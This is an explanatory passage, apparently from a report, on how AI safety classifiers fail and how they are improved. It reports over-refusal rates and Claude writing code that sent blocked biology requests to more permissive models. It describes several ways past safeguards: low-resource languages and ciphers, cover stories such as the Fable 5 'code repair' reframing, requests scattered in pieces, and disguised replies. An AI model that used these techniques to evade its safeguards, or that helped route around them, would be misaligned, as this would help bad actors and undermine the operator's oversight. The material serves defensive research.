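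Tests closer to the guards' normal work show the same tendency. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the harmful requests in one multilingual set and 29% in another, although about 95% of what it flagged was harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard for replies rather than requests, which caught 95.4% of harmful replies in English and 77.8% in Hindi, its weakest of 17 languages. Its developers had used failures on this benchmark to generate extra training data, so the guard may do worse elsewhere.

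*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set for African languages, with requests in ten languages including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Each realistic local scenario has both safe and unsafe requests, so a guard can't succeed just by recognising the topic. In one Swahili scenario about fake charities, for example, the safe request is about how to register a charity legally. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and labelled the requests.

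Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of about 53% or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guards mostly flagged too many harmless ones. Commercial general-purpose models did much better, as did AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, which had an F1 of 90.6%. So on this test, many of the models an operator would want to guard spotted harmful requests better than the guards did.

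### Failing to understand and failing to apply the policy

A guard may miss a harmful request in Yoruba because it can't interpret the language well enough. It may also interpret the request correctly but fail to flag it because nearly all the harmful examples in its training were in English. Translating the request into English helps with either problem, but adding harmful Yoruba examples to the training data won't do much for a guard that processes the language poorly.

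One way to tell these failures apart is to give the model a harmless task in the same language. If it can't tell a positive film review from a negative one in Yoruba, it probably can't judge requests in Yoruba either. Verma and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, the large open model whose activations their classifier uses. The classifier generally detected harm more accurately in languages where the model judged sentiment more accurately. In some languages, though, detection was fairly accurate even when sentiment accuracy was near chance. That is odd if detection requires understanding, and it may mean that the classifier tends to flag text the model can't interpret.

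*IndicGuard* (2026), which trained a separate guard for each language, provides the best sign that guards often lack examples rather than understanding. The English guard classified 86.4% of requests correctly, and the guards for ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, scored between 83.6% and 85.1%. The underlying model evidently handled these languages well enough to learn the policy in them. But such training may not cover every way of writing a language. PolyGuard was trained on Hindi and still ranked romanised Hindi texts barely better than chance, perhaps because most of its Hindi examples were in the Devanagari script.

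A simpler problem is that a classifier's scores can be systematically higher in one language than in another. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 for both languages would flag most harmless Portuguese texts of this kind. The operator can correct this by setting a separate threshold for each language, though no threshold would make a guard with an AUC of 0.54 reliable.

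The protected model can also look safer than it is when it doesn't understand a request. *TukaBench* (2026) compared attacks in English and African languages, and found that the attack success rate rose in the African languages for some models and stayed level or fell for others. The share of replies that were neither harmful nor a refusal rose sharply, because the models often failed to engage with the request. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". They had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the language of each answer out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 74 in English to 8 in the African languages. A model like that won't give much harmful help in Wolof, but the next version may be fluent enough to do so if its refusals don't carry over.

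A model's handling of risk can carry over to other languages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 for handling risk in the African languages, compared with 99 in English. It also wrote well in those languages, with a language score of 86.

### Translating or decoding first

Normalisation means converting a text to a standard form, usually plain English, before classifying it. The system identifies the language or encoding, translates or decodes the text, and gives the result to an ordinary English classifier. The classifier then doesn't have to handle Swahili or ciphers, and the operator can keep its existing policy, training data and thresholds.

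Translating text before classifying it works fairly well. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, compared this approach with multilingual classifiers, though on toxic text rather than requests to an assistant. In 13 of 16 languages, translating first beat classifiers working outside the data they were trained on. The benefit was larger where the translation system was better and the language had more resources, so translation helps least where guards tend to be weakest. After translation, a conventional trained classifier usually did better than a language model asked to judge the text, as it did in six of seven comparisons for low-resource languages.

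Translation adds a delay and a second model for every message that needs it, and it passes the translator's mistakes on to the classifier. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) warns that translating queries before moderation can distort how a filter classifies them. A local insult may become a harmless phrase in English, or an innocent idiom may become a threat. An operator could use the protected model itself as the translator, which would remove the capability gap, but each check would then take nearly as much computation as an answer.

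The developer can instead translate the training data once. *Opir* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on translations into 23 languages, and HaloGuard's developers did something similar with both languages and encodings. Each check then takes less computation, but the classifier has to learn all those languages, and small classifiers have less capacity to do so.

Unlike translation, decoding is exact if the system has the right decoder. But a decoder for one cipher can't read another, and people can invent new ciphers, including private codes they explain to the assistant during the conversation. Normalisation therefore works only for transformations the defender has anticipated. There are also theoretical limits on what a filter weaker than the model it protects can detect in encoded text.

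Trying many decoders on every message increases the number of harmless messages blocked by mistake. Suppose a system applies 20 decoders to each message, classifies all 20 results, and blocks the message if any is flagged. Most of the results will be gibberish. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and the errors are independent, the system will block 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of harmless messages. That is about twenty times the error rate of a single check, and more than most operators would accept. The system can reduce this rate by decoding only text that looks encoded, but then it won't decode a disguise that resembles ordinary writing.

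### Comparing the request with known attacks

A semantic codebook avoids the translation step. It is a fixed collection of known harmful requests in English, and the system flags a new request if its meaning is close enough to any of them. The system compares meanings using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, treated as the coordinates of a point. A multilingual embedding model is trained to place a sentence and its translation near each other.

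The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

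Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a codebook of 13,811 English attack prompts. They embedded each prompt as 1,024 numbers. The score of a new request is its highest similarity to any entry:

*s*(*x*) = max over all entries **c** of cos(*f*(*x*), **c**)

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding of the request, and the system blocks the request if *s*(*x*) reaches a threshold. This method doesn't require training a classifier. To test it across languages, the researchers machine-translated English requests into Russian, Chinese and Arabic and embedded the translations directly.

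| Test set | Recall at about 1% false positives, English | The same, translated | Fall in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 26% | 20–23% | 96% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 92% | 79–88% | 50% |
| JailbreakBench | 23% | 14–21% | 44% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3% | 5–6% | 19% |

The second test set consists mostly of attacks that follow familiar patterns, and the codebook caught most of them in every language. JailbreakBench and Aegis contain more varied harmful requests, many of which resemble nothing in the codebook. On Aegis the method missed about 95% of them, and it did slightly worse in the original English than in translation, so language was not the main problem. The embeddings carried meaning across languages fairly well, but a request can share a purpose with a codebook entry without resembling it.

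AUC follows much the same pattern. It was about 0.83 in English on the first set and 0.62 on Aegis. On the second set it was 0.99 in English, but the paper reports two different ranges for the translated requests, 0.85 to 0.88 in one place and 0.98 to 0.99 in another.

The last column of the table averages over three protected models and all the languages. Its first figure is 96% of successful attacks prevented, but a filter that catches about a fifth of attacks can hardly do that, so this test probably used a much lower threshold. In another experiment on the same set, the full codebook caught 98% of harmful English requests and also flagged 80% of harmless ones.

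Adding entries to the codebook makes this trade-off worse. With a quarter of the codebook, the filter caught 95% of the harmful English requests and flagged 63% of the harmless ones. Each new entry makes the filter flag requests close to it in meaning, and some of those are harmless. Recall also depends on the embedding model. For Chinese translations from the first set, recall at the strict threshold was 22% with one model and 5% with another.

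Alanova and colleagues tested no ciphers. An embedding model is fairly small, so it has a capability gap too. If it can't decode a cipher, the embedding will probably have little to do with the hidden request. The method is useful mainly as a first filter that takes little compute and catches translated copies of known attacks.

### Using what the protected model has already understood

OMNIGUARD, the classifier built by Verma and colleagues, uses the protected model's internal activations, much like the probes described earlier. The model produces these activations anyway when it processes a request. If it can interpret a sentence in Swahili, some of its activations should represent the sentence's meaning, and the classifier can use them without having to interpret Swahili itself.

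A language model processes text in a series of layers, and some layers represent meaning in a way that depends less on the language than others do. To find the best one, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of English sentences and their translations, and recorded the activations at each layer. They then calculated a "U-Score" for each layer:

*U* = (average cosine similarity of a sentence and its translation) − (average cosine similarity of a sentence and the translation of a different sentence)

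The subtraction is necessary because some layers give all sentences similar activations. Suppose the average similarity at one layer is 0.90 for translations and 0.85 for unrelated sentences. That layer scores only 0.05 because it hardly distinguishes one meaning from another. A layer with averages of 0.80 and 0.30 scores 0.50 and is far more useful.

Layer 57 of 81 had the highest score. Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network on the activations from that layer, and others on the activations from different layers. Averaged over four test sets, the layer 57 network had an accuracy of 73%, compared with 64% for layer 10, 68% for layer 75 and 59% for the last layer.

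Training needed only 2,800 English examples, translated into 36 other languages and encodings. The classifier was 82% accurate on languages and encodings absent from the training data, compared with 75% for PolyGuard after fine-tuning on the same 37 languages and encodings. However, some of the unseen encodings were similar to those in training because they also shifted the alphabet. The classifier adds almost no delay because the protected model has already done most of the computation. In a timing test, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard.

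Independent evidence suggests that models handle harm similarly across languages. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested pruning, which removes selected weights from a model. Pruning reduced harmful replies to translated requests in every model and in all ten languages tested, including Swahili and Javanese. If each language had its own mechanism for producing harmful text, one intervention would be unlikely to work in all of them.

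U-Scores were much lower for encodings, so the model does not seem to represent an encoded sentence in nearly the same way as the original. OMNIGUARD's 73% accuracy on encodings is far above that of most guards, but below what a guard would get by flagging everything. On the two translated test sets that include harmless texts, PolyGuard was slightly more accurate overall, with 78% and 77% against OMNIGUARD's 77% and 75%. OMNIGUARD's lead comes from the sets that contain only harmful requests, where false positives can't lower the score. Verma and colleagues report no false-positive rate for encoded text, so it is unclear how many harmless puzzles their classifier would block.

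They used the same method for images and speech, with other models that can process them. Average accuracy was 95% for harmful combinations of images and text, and 93% for speech. The classifier caught nearly all harmful requests written inside images, except in one test set where the text in the image was also encoded and it caught 0.4%.

The method depends on what the protected model understands, but this matters less than it might seem, because a model that can't understand a request is also unlikely to answer it usefully. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which is a more practical restriction. The developer of a closed model can use it, but a company that rents the model through an interface can't.

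### Why not simply block what the classifier can't read?

If ciphers are so hard to check, an operator could refuse all requests that use them. Few people need to talk to an assistant in code, and a refusal does them little harm. Anthropic's rule against agreeing on a cipher with the assistant is a limited version of this. If its later classifiers kept the rule, it can't have affected many people, because those classifiers added very few refusals on ordinary traffic.

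There seems to be no good published count of how often people send encoded text for harmless reasons. Programmers certainly do, because web pages, emails and configuration files routinely contain encoded data. Suppose that one message in 1,000 includes some, and that 2% of those messages are harmful. Out of a million messages, a ban on encoded text would block 20 harmful ones and 980 harmless ones. Nearly everyone affected would be a legitimate user, even though the overall false-positive rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. On a service for programmers, the ban would block a much larger share of harmless messages.

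Blocking unfamiliar languages is harder to defend. Azime and colleagues found some evidence of its likely effect by accident, while choosing a model to grade answers. Claude Fable 5 failed or declined to grade 3.4% of cases with a harmless request in English and 10.8% of those in African languages, though the answers being graded may have caused some of these refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined none of the harmless cases in either set of languages, so unfamiliar languages don't have to cause false alarms.

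A ban also requires the system to detect text it can't read, and a guard's score doesn't show whether the guard could read the text. Many people write Hindi online in the ordinary Latin alphabet. All three guards in the study by Sabadin and colleagues flagged fewer harmless texts in this romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate there. An operator who looked only at false positives would conclude that the guards worked best for Hindi speakers. The system would need a separate check for whether the guard can read the text, and operators could use that check to send messages to a stronger model instead of blocking them. For languages that a system handles badly, Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to human reviewers who speak them.

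## How do role-play and other framings mislead it?

Even with the full text of a request, a classifier can get its purpose wrong, because a framing such as a story or a professional claim can supply a misleading explanation. Suppose the person who wants to hurt the man in accounts asks for the insult as a line in a sitcom. The request mentions the sitcom explicitly, but the classifier has to infer the real target from the details. If it treats the request as help with comedy, it gives it a low score.

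A classifier that accepts the stated purpose of a request is usually right, since most people who say they are writing a sitcom probably are. One that treated every explanation as a disguise would block nurses, security staff and others who explain why they are asking to get a better answer.

### False framings and real ambiguity

A reader can sometimes tell from the text that a framing is false. If the sitcom request includes the colleague's real name and the days he works, a careful reader would notice that the script doesn't need those details. Other requests stay ambiguous however carefully anyone reads them, like the question about a lock, which either a locksmith or a burglar could ask.

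Bayes' rule expresses the difference in numbers:

odds of a harmful aim after reading the text = odds before reading it × P(text | harmful aim) / P(text | harmless aim)

If one in 100 people who ask about some subject means harm, the odds are 1 to 99. When both groups are equally likely to write a particular text, the odds stay at 1 to 99, and no classifier can improve on that without information from outside the text. But if the text contains a detail that is 50 times as common among people who mean harm, the odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about one in three. A text with a false framing contains such details, but the classifier gives them too little weight.

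A fictional framing rarely changes what an answer would do in the real world, so a classifier can often ignore the story and judge the underlying request. Professional claims are harder to handle because the right answer may depend on whether the claim is true, which the classifier can't check. For example, a question about dangerous doses may call for a different answer if the user really is a nurse.

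### When the classifier repeats the cover story

The classifiers that Ferrao and colleagues trained on AIMS write out the user's goal, so their mistakes show how a framing misleads them. The human annotators had instructions to describe the underlying goal and leave out the framing. When the model fine-tuned on their sentences wrongly passed a disguised request, its account of the goal tended to repeat words such as "hypothetical", "educational" or "researcher" and omit the harmful part. In one case, the annotator wrote that the user wanted a lecture about a fictional substance similar to a known toxin. The model's account mentioned the hypothetical substance but not the toxin, and the model labelled the request safe.

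| Test set | Errors by the fine-tuned model | Harmful requests labelled safe | Harmless requests labelled harmful | Errors that all three later models repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS validation set | 61 | 64% | 36% | 34% |
| WildGuardTest | 205 | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| ToxicChat | 252 | 48% | 52% | 27% |

On the first two test sets, which contain many disguised requests, most errors were harmful requests that the classifier missed. On ToxicChat, slightly more than half of the errors were false alarms, and alarming words triggered many of them. Most ToxicChat requests are also harmless, so a classifier has far more chances to raise a false alarm.

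Some of these false alarms occurred even though the classifier understood the user's goal. One ToxicChat user asked the chatbot to impersonate a data scientist. The fine-tuned model described this goal correctly but labelled it harmful, apparently because of a suspicious word. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the same description and labelled it safe. This second model corrected 71 false alarms on ToxicChat, and in six of them the two models' descriptions were nearly identical.

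The last column of the table compares the fine-tuned model with three improved ones, two trained by preference learning and one by reinforcement learning. It is a generous measure because it counts an error as corrected if any of the three got the request right, and it ignores new errors on requests the fine-tuned model had judged correctly. On WildGuardTest, the three models together corrected 69% of the errors, yet their F1 scores were 0.856, 0.851 and 0.863, compared with 0.856 for the fine-tuned model. Each must have introduced about as many errors as it removed. On ToxicChat, F1 rose from 0.664 to between 0.708 and 0.743, so the corrections there were mostly real gains. Ferrao and colleagues found that preference learning helped more with cover stories and reinforcement learning helped more with false alarms.

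None of the three methods fixed about 30% of the errors, and a model that understood requests better might still have made some of them. In one request, a self-described civil engineer wants a safe, controlled way to destroy a huge old structure. The request is annotated as harmful, but all four models labeled it safe and described it as a request for a demolition guide, an answer that Ferrao and colleagues concede is "not obviously incorrect". Other errors in this group involved dual-use requests where the models described the goal reasonably well but the correct label was open to dispute. The rest included harmless requests with suggestive wording, such as one for party-game dares that all four models flagged.

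Framings can also cause errors in the training labels. When the annotators relabelled the requests from WildGuardMix, they changed 18.7% of the adversarial ones from safe to harmful, but only 7.0% of the others. A classifier trained on the original labels would have learned to classify some harmful requests with cover stories as safe.

### Fable 5 and the repair of insecure code

In June 2026, a dispute over one such framing took two of Anthropic's most capable models out of use for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

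Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, to review their report (Fortune, 2026). According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and it refused to review the code for security problems. The model accepted the task when they presented it as ordinary code repair. They then manually turned its output, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

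The framing was largely accurate, because the model did repair the code. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and the finished repair shows where the flaw was. Both requests could therefore give the user much the same information, which defenders and attackers could both use. The safeguards treated the two requests differently because of how the researchers presented the task.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. By the company's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in routine programming.

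Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of an exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris, who says Anthropic did not pay her, reached a similar conclusion. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the researchers asked questions that normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Techzine, a trade publication, also considered the bypass minor at most, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics.

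Administration officials rejected this argument and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). One official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

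The government's case is harder to assess because it comes mostly from unnamed people. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the official letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, three days after the order.

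The two sides also seem to have been arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it covers only the flaws in that report. The officials may have worried that the same framing would work on harder flaws, which only a model of Mythos's strength could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but a test on easy flaws can't rule out that it could.

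### The grant application on chikungunya

A biology case was harder to judge, even for people with far more evidence than a classifier has. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a request that the company's biology classifier blocked in May. The user wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The research concerned the ability of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, to spread and evade immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

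The application suggested the scientists were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application. The investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform hid its users' locations, and its developers later had it use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

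All this was good evidence that the platform's operators were evading Anthropic's rules, but it didn't establish what the scientists wanted to do with the virus. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because it was uncertain about their aims. Without the names, outsiders can't check Anthropic's account.

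Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude helped edit documents describing it, which emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost rather than those it had gained. Claude also wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models, because the developer had presented this as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

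The same threat report describes another grant application that the classifier allowed. It proposed to study how a gene in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, suppresses the immune system. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The applicants emphasised that removing the gene weakens the virus, but Anthropic points out that the knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the gene's function. The stated aim may well have been true, but the results could still be used for other purposes.

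Even a classifier that always identified users' intentions correctly might miss some harmful requests. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so if they had asked an assistant for help, the classifier would have classified their intentions as harmless.

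Cases like these are a small part of what Anthropic finds. It counted roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, and most were ordinary civilian science. A classifier that judged requests by affiliation alone would mostly have blocked harmless work.

### Alternatives to guessing intent

An operator has to do something with an ambiguous request even if nobody can determine its purpose. Let *p* be the probability that the sender means harm, *H* the additional harm that an answer would then make possible, and *B* the benefit that a refusal would deny to an honest sender. Refusing does less damage than answering if

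*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If one sender in 100 means harm, refusing makes sense only when *H* is more than 99 times *B*. A joke about an accountant never meets that condition, but a virus that might cause a pandemic easily could. An intent classifier estimates *p* from the text. The operator can also focus on *H*, get better evidence about *p* by verifying the user, or give a limited answer that reduces *H* and preserves some of *B*.

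Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 focus largely on *H*. They classify cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. Fixing a simple or already identified flaw is benign. Finding flaws is low-risk if other models or tools can find them, and high-risk if other widely available models would miss them. So the category of a request to find flaws depends on how much the answer would add to what people can already do.

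Anthropic uses the same idea in a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The sum determines the level, and assessors may raise that level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

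If Anthropic's comparison of models is correct, the Amazon finding would also be rated CJS-0, even though the technique was easy to discover and use. Anthropic is proposing rules that would have cleared its own product, and Techzine objects to a leading developer preparing rules that others may have to follow. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but Techzine notes that OpenAI is not among them.

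Judging capability creates problems that better rules wouldn't remove. A classifier may have to decide whether other models could find a flaw that nobody has found yet. Experts also lose help with legitimate work. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the high-risk work that penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, do every day. Yet someone who admits to a harmful aim could still get any help that was available elsewhere, unless the operator has a separate rule about stated intent, as OpenAI does. There is also a risk that limits will loosen step by step, because once one developer releases a capability, its competitors can argue that releasing it too adds no harm.

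Verifying users before granting access gives the operator evidence that no text can provide. Anthropic writes that, in penetration testing and similar work, legitimate requests differ from harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It intends to keep blocking such requests on Fable 5 until it can better restrict them to known good actors. It already gives Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. In biology, Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities.

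People without a recognised employer lose the most under such a system. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist in an excluded country may have a good reason to ask and no way to prove it. Everyone else loses some privacy, because the operator must check identities and keep records to detect abuse. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days and admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. Defenders can suffer when access is too narrow, which is why Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the June controls.

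Verification also establishes who someone is more reliably than what they will do. The chikungunya researchers were working scientists, and an identity check might have confirmed that. A verified person can share or sell access. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It faced no real verification, but a stricter system would give resellers a reason to buy or steal verified accounts.

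An operator can give a limited answer instead of choosing between full help and refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues described, rewards an assistant for giving whatever help it safely can. Anthropic gets a similar effect by switching models. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An honest user still gets an answer, though it may be less detailed or skillful than the stronger model's. But a dishonest user gets that answer too, and general advice can be enough for someone who already knows the rest.

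Sending a request to a weaker model reduces harm only if that model is worse at the task. In the Amazon case, the weaker model, Opus 4.8, apparently wasn't worse, since it could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The new classifier may therefore have more effect on which model answers than on what the user learns.

A bird flu case is better evidence for this approach. A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments that Anthropic considered capable of producing a more dangerous virus. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. But Anthropic is judging its own models, and clerical help over thousands of messages still saves a researcher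 considerable time.

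## Why judge the request and the reply together?

A framing can mislead a classifier even when it has the full request. Other disguises work because separate classifiers check the request and the reply, and neither text reveals the purpose by itself. For example, the reply "The second one, and say it while everyone is listening" could be advice about a wedding toast or about which insult would hurt a coworker most, and a reader would need the question to tell which.

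Sharma and colleagues built Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a pair that divided the work this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in that design and then changed it in three steps. They gave one classifier both the request and the reply, put another classifier that needed less computation in front of it, and finally replaced the one in front with a linear probe.

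### What separate checks miss

Some attackers scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a large amount of harmless material and have the protected model reassemble it. The request classifier receives all the pieces, so in principle it has the information it needs. But each piece looks harmless by itself, and the classifier has to recognize that some of them belong together. The protected model is usually better at this than a smaller classifier, so this attack is another example of the capability gap.

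Other attackers get the protected model to answer in words that have a different meaning in that conversation, so the reply classifier receives a text that seems to be about an innocent subject. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a classifier can still interpret many disguised replies without the request, including replies in common encodings. But if only the request explains what the words mean, even a perfect reply classifier could not tell that the reply is harmful, because the same reply could appear in a harmless conversation.

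Both methods usually make the protected model's answers worse, but the loss varies so much between attacks that a defender can't rely on it.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

An exchange classifier first scores the request by itself, as a request classifier would. It then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the protected model writes it, taking the request into account each time. The software stores the results of processing the request, so the classifier doesn't have to process it again for every batch.

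Judging the request and the reply together helps when the meaning of the reply depends on the request. It also helps with dispersed requests, because the protected model often has to reassemble such a request to answer it, which leaves traces in the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that these traces often resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its request classifiers to block. The exchange classifier can therefore catch a request it missed at first, once the protected model has reassembled it.

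The change needed no new kind of training. The existing request classifier worked well when the researchers simply applied it to whole exchanges.

The researchers compared the exchange classifier with their own version of the older pair of classifiers. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic offered bounties for universal jailbreaks and graded the answers as it had in 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions.

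Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight, after 100 hours.

The rate of discovery was about half as high for the exchange classifier as for the older pair, but the two systems also used different models to check replies. The older pair used Claude 3.5 Haiku for requests and a smaller model for replies, while the exchange classifier was built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked both. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger model on replies, which would have helped even without the request. A cleaner experiment would run the same model on the same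 replies, with and without the requests.

The older pair of classifiers also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the 2025 tests suggested that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

Using the larger model on every reply also raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%. The next two changes were mainly meant to lower that cost.

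### A cheaper check in front

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision.

The first stage can use a very low threshold for flagging messages because it doesn't refuse anything. In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Refusing one message in ten would make an assistant unusable, but a false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computation.

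The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, together they catch 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. No improvement to the second stage could raise that figure above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming.

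The second stage uses Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first uses an internal model about a third as expensive. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, running the first on all traffic costs about 0.33 units per exchange, and running the second on a tenth of traffic adds 0.10. The first stage accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer classifier model and more efficient software alone would have cut compute by a factor of 3, and the cascade roughly halved what remained.

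Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. They spent an average of 33 hours on each vulnerability. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

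### A probe on the protected model

Because the first stage accounted for most of the cascade's cost, the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. While the protected model processes a conversation, it produces a long list of numbers, its activations, at every token and in every layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*z*(*t*) = **w** · **a**(*t*) + *b*

*p*(*t*) = σ(*z*(*t*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*(*t*)))

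Here **a**(*t*) contains the activations after token *t*, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The function σ turns the raw score *z*(*t*), called a logit, into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3 to about 0.95.

The probe, like OMNIGUARD, adds very little computation because it reuses the protected model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on all of these activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

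OMNIGUARD used activations from one carefully chosen layer, but Anthropic's probe worked best with activations from every layer and got worse as the researchers removed layers.

#### Averaging over 16 tokens

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each logit with the average of the latest 16:

*m*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16

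Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. The token with a logit of 8 would give a probability of harm above 0.999 by itself, but the average logit is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.375, which gives a probability of about 0.20. A harmful passage usually produces high scores for many tokens in a row, so it soon raises the average.

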